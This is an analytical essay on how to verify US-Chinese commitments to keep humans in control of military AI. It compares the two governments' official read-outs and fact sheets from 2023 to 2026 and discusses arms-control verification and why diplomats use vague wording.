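# Verifying bilateral commitments on military AI when official statements are vague

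## Read-outs, military AI and what verification means

US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI), according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention armed forces. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, published nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

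An outsider cannot tell from these texts whether the two leaders agreed on a rule for their armed forces, or whether each said something about AI that the other did not object to. Verifying a promise between governments means finding out whether each of them keeps it. That work starts with establishing who wrote each text, who approved it, and whether the other government saw it before its release.

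### Kinds of official text

A read-out is one government's published account of a meeting or call. In Washington, staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy office, draft it and may start before the leaders have spoken. An unnamed source in CNN's *White House blames NSC aide for discrepancy between readout and new transcript* said the council's expert on the country normally corrects the draft afterwards so that it lists the topics that actually came up. The source was discussing Trump's April 2019 call with Ukraine's president-elect, Volodymyr Zelensky. According to the read-out, Trump promised to help Ukraine root out corruption, but AP's *White House releases notes of 1st Trump-Zelensky call* (2019) reported that the rough transcript contains no mention of corruption. CNN's source thought the White House might have sent out the earlier draft.

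The other side does not clear a read-out and sometimes objects to it. Turkey once complained that a State Department summary of a ministers' meeting included matters that nobody had raised. The US Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, re-read the summary and called it "spot on", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and Turkey clash over bland summary of Pompeo meeting*. Read-outs also have no required form. In Froman and Doshi, *Trump, Xi, and the Making of a Presidential Phone Call*, Rush Doshi, who prepared several of President Biden's calls with Xi, counted a post by Trump on his own social network as the US read-out of a 2025 call, though he judged some of the post "almost certainly overstated".

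Chinese read-outs have several audiences. Brookings' *Unpacking the Chinese readouts of Blinken's meetings in Beijing* (2023) lists citizens who want to see their leaders stand firm, officials who need to know whether they may talk to Americans again, and foreign governments. It also describes a practice that is important for verification. Beijing had collected remarks by Biden's officials, rephrased them, and presented them as five American commitments, including no new Cold War and no attempt to change China's system. Washington had never agreed to them as a list. Bessent's remark about Shenzhen has the same structure with the roles reversed, since an American official is telling the world what Xi accepted.

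Even one government's accounts of a meeting can differ. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the Chinese-language report of the Shenzhen meeting, says Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI since September 2026. Xinhua's English version leaves that out.

A fact sheet is a longer list of results, again from one government and mainly for its own public. After trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) announced that the two countries had issued a joint statement. Both delegations had accepted the wording of the joint statement, but White House staff wrote the fact sheet alone, and only the fact sheet has "Historic Trade Win" in its title. Fact sheets are still useful when they can be compared with a statement from the other government. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI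 safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents after the Washington summit of September 2026, and two matching announcements are much better evidence than one. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Xi still used "artificial intelligence" in both of Xinhua's accounts of Shenzhen two months later.

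A joint statement is a single text that two governments issue after their negotiators agree on the wording and each delegation clears it at home. Its commitments are usually political, as the Department of Energy's *International Commitments Primer* explains, and may or may not announce a later legal agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that such texts can still create moral and political incentives to comply, and can set out the expected terms of a binding agreement before governments conclude one. They are also very common. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, gathered more than three thousand non-binding US agreements, including both joint statements and more formal documents. A joint statement helps anyone checking conduct because both governments have endorsed the same words, so neither can later claim that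 the other invented them.

A treaty binds its parties under international law, and in the United States it needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. Presidents can also conclude binding "executive agreements" without that vote. The United States has told the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, in a submission that it avoids the word "agreement" for non-binding texts so that the word continues to signal a legal obligation. Ministers speaking on television are less careful with such terms, so Bessent's use of "agreed" does not show what legal form any commitment takes.

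A minister's remark to the press may not have been cleared by anyone, but it can occasionally carry legal weight. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, including one the defence minister made in a television interview. But those were French officials' statements about France, and the court looked for an intention to be bound. An American secretary cannot create an obligation for China by describing what Xi agreed to.

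Such a remark may have no agreed document behind it. A US law, the Case-Zablocki Act, was amended in 2022 to require the State Department to send Congress the texts of important non-binding instruments. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) includes a multilateral political understanding on the responsible military use of AI among the texts reported, so a written promise on the subject can reach Congress this way. Two gaps in the law matter for Shenzhen. It exempts instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. It also appears to have no explicit rule that officials must write down the substance of a non-binding oral agreement, as they must for a binding one. Each side usually keeps its own private record, as the Cold War historian Radchenko describes in *Trump, Lavrov,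 and the Long History of Things that Never Happened*. Outsiders see those records only if one of the governments releases them.

### What counts as military AI

Military AI is AI that armed forces use, and the term covers software with almost nothing else in common. Sorting this software by use shows how much the meaning of "human control" varies.

| Use | What the software does | What a human in control would do |
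|---|---|---|
| Support functions | Orders spare parts, schedules repairs, sorts personnel files | Approve the order, or fix the mistake later |
| Intelligence and decision support | Reads imagery and intercepts, summarises reports, drafts options | Judge the product before acting on it |
| Target selection | Proposes objects or people to strike | Accept or reject each proposal |
| Autonomous weapons | Choose and attack targets once someone has activated them | Decide when and where to activate the weapon |
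| Nuclear command and control | Warns of attack, carries orders and, in the extreme case, releases weapons | Decide on use, and carry out the order |

A promise of human control can cover one row of this table or all five. The narrowest version covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 should stay with people. Bessent's version is hard to place because he went from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" in the same sentence. Read literally, the first phrase includes even a program that orders spare parts, while the second could leave out a drone that picks its own targets weeks into a campaign, as long as a general ordered the campaign. There is a separate dispute about how much the person must know and do for the control to be real.

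The rows also overlap, most seriously in the nuclear case. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, an effort to apply AI to military imagery, describes the structure of nuclear command in Shanahan (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. US doctrine separates nuclear command and control, meaning the president's exercise of authority, from the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises it. That authority has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. A promise about launch concerns the last two, deciding and directing. AI could enter through any of the five, and also through systems that nobody classes as nuclear, such as a language model that an analyst uses to draft an assessment, or an image classifier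 built for conventional targeting. A president with minutes to respond to a warning would still make the decision, but might not know that software had shaped the information behind it.

Shanahan found no evidence, as of September 2025, that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while authority stayed with humans. These two statements are compatible only if using AI to speed up a decision does not count as putting it into the decision procedure, and a general promise leaves that undefined.

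### Monitoring, verification and compliance

People use the words "monitoring", "verification" and "compliance" loosely, but they mean different things in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers until it expired in February 2026. Counting silos on a satellite photograph is monitoring. Verification is judging from that count, and its likely errors, whether the other side has stayed within 700. Compliance means that it actually has, whether or not anyone can establish this.

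Compliance with a political commitment has only its everyday meaning of doing what was promised. Non-binding agreements, as Bradley and colleagues define them, do not trigger the rules of international law on compliance and on responsibility for a breach, so a government that ignores one does not break the law by doing so.

The usual U.S. test of how sure a verifying state must be is whether verification is "effective". Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the standard explanation to the Senate in 1988. If the other side exceeded the limits in a militarily significant way, the United States would have to detect it early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This test allows small violations as long as large ones are detected in time. That was reasonable for missiles, since a dozen hidden launchers would hardly change a balance of several hundred, and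 building several hundred more takes years.

For military AI, the same test gives very different results from row to row. Governments don't need to verify who approves spare parts. If an army let software approve its strikes, the violation would build up over weeks and many attacks, and another government that noticed after a month could still respond. A nuclear launch without a human decision is militarily significant the first time, and discovering it afterwards is useless. Effective verification would have to catch the preparation for such a launch, either when the software is installed or when an order delegates authority to it.

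### Why software is harder to count than missiles

Long-range missiles are large, come from a small number of factories, and sit in silos that satellites can photograph. Satellites cannot photograph software. Two drones that look identical may differ only in a software setting that determines whether an operator must approve each strike.

Copying makes verification even harder. Inspectors can confirm that a missile has been destroyed by watching a state cut it up, but a program deleted in front of them may survive on other drives. Software also changes quickly, so an inspection covers only the version installed at the time, which the operator can replace that night.

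Beyond these practical problems, the two kinds of promise differ more fundamentally. A missile limit concerns objects, while a promise of human control concerns events, since a person is supposed to make the decision each time. If a government handed over all its targeting code, which it will not do, inspectors could confirm that the program asks for approval. They would still not know whether the officer at the screen weighs each request or presses "yes" four hundred times a shift.

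The negotiators of SALT II, a 1979 US-Soviet treaty that never entered into force, faced a similar problem because satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried. They agreed that once a state had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. This counting rule relied on missile tests, which radar could detect. An equivalent rule for AI might count every drone of a given type as autonomous once one of them had attacked a target without an operator's approval. It would work much less well, because a state can test software in an indoor simulator, where others can't observe it. Tying commitments to something observable still seems the right approach.

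### Whether a commitment is advancing and whether it is being kept

Progress means moving from a general statement towards agreed terms, domestic rules and ways of checking compliance. Much of the evidence for it is public. It would be progress if Washington and Beijing replaced their separate accounts with a joint statement that named target selection, but this would not show what either army was doing. The incident channel announced in September 2026 is a modest step of this kind. Xinhua reports that the two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it does not connect the plan with AI. According to AsiaOne, Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

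Evidence of compliance has to come from the armed forces themselves, and it can contradict what progress in the talks suggests. A government that never meant to automate a nuclear launch keeps the 2024 promise without doing anything, even if talks stopped a year ago. Diplomats may also be making progress on a text in the same month that a drone unit removes the approval step because it slows the crews down.

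## What the official accounts have said, from 2023 to 2026

Between November 2023 and November 2026, American and Chinese leaders or officials held seven meetings that bear on military AI. The two governments did not issue a joint statement on the subject after any of them. Each published its own account or had a spokesman or minister describe the result, so anyone who wants to know what they agreed has to compare the two versions.

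| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Who names military use | Date, office or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | The leaders "affirmed the need" to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks | The presidents agreed to set up a governmental dialogue on AI | Neither | None |
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | The two sides exchanged views on AI safety; Washington raised Chinese misuse | The two sides exchanged views; Beijing objected to American restrictions | Neither | None |
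| Lima, November 2024 | The leaders "affirmed" human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same commitment in closely matching words | Both | None |
| Busan, October 2025 | A fact sheet on trade, without AI | Xi listed AI among several promising fields for cooperation | Neither | None |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A fact sheet that presents the summit as a package of deals | The leaders "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI | Not the Chinese account | None in the Chinese account |
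| Washington, September 2026 | The two countries "established" a dialogue on SI and agreed on a channel for SI incidents | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of an AI dialogue, and on a channel for AI incidents | Neither, in connection with AI | Next exchange "by" November (US) or "in" November (China); no check |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: the leaders "agreed that humans should always be involved" in military decisions | Xi: the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Only Bessent | None |

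Some entries have stronger sources than others. The American entry for Lima comes from a White House read-out, while the American entry for Shenzhen comes from a television interview.

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Days before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unnamed sources, that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and out of the control of nuclear warheads. Neither government's account of the meeting contains such a pledge. The White House said the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese account was firmer about the talks, listing a dialogue on AI among the things the two presidents had agreed to start.

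That conversation took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the US National Security Council and State Department met a delegation led by Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Afterwards, each government devoted much of its account to its own complaints. The White House wrote that the American side had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry wrote that its side had protested against American restrictions. Neither account mentioned armed forces or gave a date for a second round. Both contain so little detail that participants' later recollections are a better guide to what happened.

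In Lima six months later, Biden and Xi did name a military use. The White House wrote that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It added that they stressed that military AI should develop "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account contains both points in closely matching words. Press offices working separately seldom produce such similar wording, so negotiators very probably agreed on it in advance. The result is about as close to a joint statement as two separate read-outs can get.

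The commitment is still narrow. The sentence about nuclear weapons does not contain the word AI, which appears only in the surrounding sentences. It covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warning and planning that come before it. Its verb is "affirm", which governments use for positions they already hold, and the United States had put a human "in the loop" of nuclear decisions in its published nuclear policy two years earlier. Neither government had to change anything, name a responsible office or report back. The sentence about military AI in general covers much more but is much weaker, because no observer could establish that an army had been imprudent.

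### Busan and Beijing

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of Trump's second term in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. In the Chinese account, Xi named AI among several fields where the two countries could work together, along with illegal immigration, telephone fraud, money laundering and infectious disease. The White House's fact sheet covered rare earths, fentanyl and soybeans and did not mention AI. Neither government repeated the Lima commitment, then less than a year old.

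When Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments again gave different accounts of the summit. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens by promising "stability and confidence for businesses and consumers". Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026) begins with Xi asking whether the two countries can overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the idea that a rising power and an established one tend to end up at war. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a China scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two read-outs in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* and wrote that Washington was advertising deals while Beijing was advertising a doctrine. Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability", but in Liu's reading they meant different things by it.

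The Chinese statement about AI came five days after the talks, and only because a journalist asked. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. Guo gave no date and named no office. Guo said the purpose was to promote AI's development and improve its governance, and did not mention armed forces. This was the second time Beijing had announced an agreement to begin such a dialogue. The first was at Woodside, and the governments held one session in the two and a half years between the announcements.

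### Washington

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026 produced the closest match between the two governments' accounts since Lima. The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of 25 September. About ten hours later, Xinhua published the Chinese list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh item.

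Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American sentences in full. They announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese item repeats both phrases word for word, except that it uses "AI" instead of "SI". The two lists differ more on Iran. The White House wrote that the country can never have a nuclear weapon, while the Chinese item refers to Iran honouring its commitment not to develop one. The AI passage looks as if officials negotiated it line by line, which makes it better evidence than a longer account that the other side's text didn't match.

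The second difference is over the date of the next exchange. The White House said "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November 2026", so a session in October would have met the American version but not the Chinese one. Now that November has passed, it matters more what "exchange" means. Yonhap thought the phrase referred to the meeting of Trump and Xi expected in Shenzhen. On that reading, the one sentence about AI in the Chinese account of Shenzhen could be enough to keep the promise. If the word means a session of officials, a summit would not count.

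Neither government connected what it said about AI with armed forces. The AI item in the Chinese list does not mention the militaries. After its eight numbered items, the list has a separate paragraph in which the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News reported that both governments had announced faster work on this. Such a memorandum might one day cover an accident with an autonomous drone, but the paragraph does not mention AI.

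The item on AI also lacks definitions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quoted Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who warned in the same week as the agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios was objecting to international control of the technology, which is different from a promise between two armies, but his objection would also apply to any international body the two governments might ask to check that promise.

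### "Super intelligence"

The change of name was Trump's idea. Yonhap reported that he disliked the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound "fake". He said all US documents would use the "much more accurate" term. He used it before the United Nations in September 2026, and the White House then announced that Xi had agreed to it.

The Chinese list has eight items, including two pandas for the Atlanta zoo, and none of them mentions a new name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes Xi telling Trump during the visit that the two sides "can continue AI dialogue" and should guard together against misuse. Xi may have agreed that Americans could use whatever name they liked, but Chinese official texts have kept the old one. The White House's claim is therefore a useful test of how far an American fact sheet can be trusted as a record of what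 Xi accepted.

The new name also makes it harder to check what a commitment covers. The Trump administration now uses "SI" to mean all AI, including a program that sorts photographs, while researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds people at nearly everything. If a future text bars "SI" from launching attacks, the ban would cover an ordinary target-recognition program under the administration's definition but not under the researchers'. A government that wanted to keep such a program could choose the researchers' definition without denying that it had signed. Neither government has published a definition, though one sentence would be enough to settle the question.

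### Shenzhen

The English version of China's read-out of 19 November 2026 has one sentence on AI, after drugs, illegal migration and online fraud and immediately before Taiwan. In it, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". A few paragraphs earlier, Xinhua wrote that "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for the relationship, but on AI it reported only what Xi had said. The Chinese-language report adds Trump's proposal to cooperate on super intelligence, also as one leader's statement rather than an agreement.

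Treasury Secretary Bessent, just back from the trip, went much further on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne reported him as saying that Trump and Xi had agreed always to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let SI be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne also reported that the agreement requires "other safeguards" but did not name them. Anyone turning these remarks into a rule would have to decide how much "major" and "involved" leave out. The title of Udinmwen's article went further than Bessent had, putting humans "in charge" of military AI.

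In the Chinese read-out, Xi recommends something about all AI, while in Bessent's version Xi and Trump agree on something about armed forces. The accounts do not contradict each other, since AI that "always remains under human control" would include military AI. The published words fit two explanations. Xi may have made the general remark and Trump may have assented, with Bessent later describing the exchange in terms an American audience would find concrete. Or the two leaders may have discussed weapons in some detail, and Beijing preferred to leave this out.

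There is reason to discount Bessent's version somewhat, because he had a motive to make an exchange of views sound like a deal. He presented the agreement as one of the major achievements of a tour that "produced few tangible victories", according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). But he had also led the American side in the September talks on AI and was better placed than most to know what Xi had said. AsiaOne's report, a Reuters story, is based on the interview and cites no White House document.

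Beijing does not appear to have confirmed or denied any of it, though a short answer at one of the foreign ministry's daily briefings would be easy to miss. The ministry published the transcript *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2026* before Bessent spoke, and nobody at that briefing asked about military AI. The transcript does show how the ministry handles questions about summits. When a reporter asked about Xi's three-way meeting with Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen, Guo referred the reporter to the read-out. The ministry gave much the same answer on 23 November, when another reporter asked whether such meetings might weaken international organisations. If Beijing treats its read-out as its full public position, we would expect it to stay silent about Bessent's remark whether or not the remark was accurate,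 so its silence should not count as consent.

### Ministers' meetings

Most of the detail about these talks has come from ministers, most of whom deal with trade. But in April 2024 it was the foreign ministers, Antony Blinken and Wang Yi, who announced the Geneva session after meeting in Beijing, and diplomats and security officials attended it. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, written around the time of the Beijing summit two years later, cited Reuters reports that the trade negotiating teams now coordinated AI issues for both governments. It attributed this to the trade teams' frequent meetings and stable channel, and predicted that the dialogue would lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models.

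According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that the two sides held their first AI dialogue in September "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", during the eighth round of trade talks. Xinhua filed its report, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), under business and called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, the same adjectives the commerce ministry used for the tariff talks. So the dialogue that the two presidents "established" on 25 September had already been held once, under a vice-premier and a Treasury secretary. Stan reported that the American side used those talks to propose an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. This is the closest the trade teams have publicly come to a military subject.

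The defence ministers have met without adding anything on AI. After seeing Dong Jun in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025, Pete Hegseth wrote that the two had agreed to set up channels between their armed forces to defuse problems, but he did not mention AI. This division of labour matters because treasury and commerce officials do not command anyone who operates a weapon and cannot describe from their own files how an army approves a strike. Bessent announced a rule for the Pentagon with no public sign that the Pentagon had helped to write it.

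About a week before Shenzhen, Bessent told members of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, that work on a new round of AI dialogue had begun on Trump's instructions. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported this as a launch. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language report, which has more of the speech, Bessent said that the dialogue should protect both countries from the technology's risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the two governments "are building" direct channels for warning each other of serious events. By that account, the incident channel was still under construction seven weeks after the governments announced it. No report of a formal session later in November seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether the governments kept the only date in the table.

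Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, it is also exposed to trade disputes. On 26 November a Bloomberg reporter asked about an American plan to raise tariffs on Chinese goods to 20 percent, and to 40 percent if the talks between the two countries collapsed. Guo replied that tariff wars serve nobody and that both countries should carry out what their presidents had agreed, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 26, 2026*. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue would lose the framework in which it meets.

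### Other pairs of states

Beijing has no general objection to joint texts about AI. When Xi visited Paris in May 2024, he and President Emmanuel Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance. Ten days later, Xi and Putin included regular consultations on AI in a long joint statement. Neither text included a way to check what either country's military does, so a joint text doesn't guarantee substance. But the two texts show that the lack of a US-Chinese one on AI has to do with that relationship or with the subject of weapons.

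The clearest wording on human control comes from the United States, Britain and France, which told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2022 that they would maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima sentence includes neither "informing", which covers the warning systems and intelligence reports that a president relies on, nor "executing", which covers the crews who carry out the order.

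Beijing had the chance to accept the broader version. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to make a statement like the one from the three allies. That September, about sixty states at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document on military AI that used almost the same words about informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. China took part but did not endorse it. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence that covers only the decision itself. The Seoul document dealt with much besides nuclear weapons, and China may have held back for other reasons. Still, the order of events suggests that Beijing was willing to commit only on the decision, and that American negotiators accepted the most they could get.

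In Shenzhen, on the day of their bilateral meeting, Trump and Xi agreed on a single text with Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints it in full. Its four points take up less than a page and cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the powers of the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt noted that the text sets no time frame for that dialogue and contains no arms control commitments.

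The declaration does not mention AI, although Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Putin offered to strengthen cooperation on AI governance and Xi asked for mechanisms to prevent crises. A sentence from Lima would have fitted easily under the fourth point and would have brought Russia into the commitment for the first time. Putin may have objected to it, or nobody may have thought of adding it to a text that the three governments plainly wanted to keep short. But since the summit produced a joint declaration, the lack of a shared text on AI cannot be excused on the grounds that the occasion did not allow for joint documents.

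The declaration also suggests that a joint text would be worth little without definitions. It warns that the court "and other similar bodies" must not abuse their jurisdiction. At the briefing on 20 November, a reporter from the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun asked Guo what counted as abuse and which bodies were similar. Guo restated China's general position on international courts and answered neither question. If a joint statement promised "human control", officials asked to define the term would probably respond the same way.

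### Verbs, dates and offices

In the table, the firmest verbs are attached to the easiest promises. The governments "agree" to or "establish" dialogues and channels. For restraint in the use of weapons, the verb was "affirmed" in Lima, and the Chinese text from Shenzhen weakens this to something Xi thinks the two countries should do. The one exception is Bessent's "agreed", which appears in a remark that no Chinese text supports. The only date in the table is for a conversation. No row gives a deadline for either army to change a procedure or a way to check that it has.

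The accounts also do not build on one another. Meetings that are making progress normally repeat the previous commitment and add to it, as the White House did with a phrase from Beijing. In May its fact sheet based strategic stability on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", so the added word had been negotiated. The Lima commitment, by contrast, is missing from the Chinese list of September, the Chinese read-out of Shenzhen and the declaration with Russia. Biden made it for the American side, and a political commitment that a new administration does not repeat may lapse without any announcement.

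The Lima statement is therefore the best text available for checking conduct, despite its age, because both governments published it. Bessent's version covers far more military uses of AI, but for now it is only an American account of what China promised. That would change if a Chinese document said China had agreed to a commitment on military AI. The leaders' next meeting, in Miami, may not produce such a document, since AsiaOne reports that the issues left over from Shenzhen are import duties and the future of the tariff truce.

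## Why governments use general language

The accounts of the US-Chinese talks on military AI are informal and vague, for different reasons. International lawyers grade agreements by how far they bind the parties, how precise they are, and whether a third party may interpret and apply them. Agreements that are strong on all three counts are called "hard law", and those that are weaker on at least one are called "soft law". Washington and Beijing's published statements about AI are weak on all three, but governments can make an agreement that is weak on one count and strong on another. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's brother privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. Both men knew which missiles the promise covered, although no court could have enforced it.

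Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, gives four reasons governments choose informal agreements: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to escape the obstacles of ratification, to act quickly and quietly, and to stay free to change or abandon the deal later. These reasons explain fairly well why there is no US-Chinese treaty on military AI, but they don't fully explain the loose wording, since two presidents could skip ratification and still issue an unsigned page that names every weapon concerned. The legal scholar Guzman calls it puzzling that states, which have few ways to enforce promises to each other, often leave out monitoring and so make their own promises harder to believe. They must be getting something in return for that loss of credibility.

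### Military options and military secrets

One benefit of general language for governments is freedom of action. Armed forces change their software constantly, and planners do not know which uses they will want in five years. A precise limit might forbid one of those uses, while a general principle lets each army interpret its own duties. If this is the motive, we would expect governments to be specific only where they lose no freedom by it.

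In Lima, the leaders were specific about the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government planned to hand to a machine, and asked only for prudence in everything else. Bessent's word "major" leaves similar room for interpretation. In May 2026, he had described the planned AI protocol as a way to keep advanced models from "non-state actors". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) noted that this moved the dialogue away from direct military competition. Both governments can accept strict rules about non-state actors without restricting their own forces.

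Governments also have a more respectable reason to protect their military options. A government that accepts a precise limit but cannot check the other side's compliance may end up restraining only its own army, and military software is at least as easy to hide as a biological weapons programme. Lipson observes that the superpowers were cautious about treaties on chemical and biological weapons because production was hard to detect and civilian plants could be converted. They did ban biological weapons in 1972, without inspections, and the Soviet Union then ran a very large secret programme.

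Governments also use general language to protect secrets. Negotiators cannot write a precise limit without describing what it covers. In the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972, the Soviet delegation did not have to supply figures for its own forces because the Americans had counted the missiles from space. But to agree on a rule for targeting software, each side would have to tell the other roughly what its programs do and where they fail, which would expose its strengths and weaknesses. We would therefore expect the texts to omit inventories, performance thresholds and named systems, and none of the published accounts contains any.

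American analysts are unsure even of China's general aims. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, says many of his colleagues wonder whether Beijing's stated focus on practical applications is a "fake out" to cover a hidden programme for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. A government may benefit from such uncertainty whether it is ahead or behind.

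### Legislatures, allies and two publics

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with a foreign counterpart and, at the same time, with the people at home whose consent the deal needs, who might be legislators, generals, ministries or companies. Each side's "win-set" is the set of all agreements its domestic groups would accept, and a deal is possible only where the two win-sets overlap.

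Two sides can sometimes agree on a vague sentence when they could not agree on a precise one. Suppose American senators would accept a ban on automated nuclear launch but no limits on drones, and Chinese generals would accept a statement about AI in general but nothing that names their nuclear forces. No specific rule would satisfy both groups, but both could accept "AI should remain under human control" because each can read its own preferred rule into it.

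One reason governments keep terms loose is that legislatures can block formal agreements. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, argues that governments may choose informal bodies when domestic constraints rule out formal ones. The constraint is severe in the United States. One of the Panama Canal treaties passed the Senate by a single vote in 1978, and the Senate never approved SALT II, which took seven years to negotiate. On AI, senators have objected to much less than a treaty. In May 2026 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, told Semafor that he doubted China was a trustworthy partner and feared that an AI channel would lead to theft of intellectual property. A clause restricting American weapons would meet stronger objections than a phone line.

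Allies also read these statements. Before the Beijing summit, Chatham House described Taiwan's leaders as nervous about American concessions on arms sales, and expected South Korea and Japan to look for signs that Washington would accommodate Chinese claims in the Pacific (*Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal*, 2026). Limits on autonomous weapons could affect the forces the United States would use to defend all three, so American negotiators have a reason to avoid naming weapons or regions. The evidence for this motive is weaker than for the others, because the allies' reported worries were about territory and arms sales, not AI.

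Vague wording also lets each leader tell a different story at home. If that is the aim, each leader should keep to his existing position in public, and the two should share a phrase that neither needs to dispute. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should ensure AI's development is "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). A day later, Bessent told American viewers about the agreement on military AI and assured them that the competition for AI supremacy would not affect it, AsiaOne reported. American viewers could conclude that they would give up nothing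 under the deal, and Chinese readers that Xi had set out a responsible principle.

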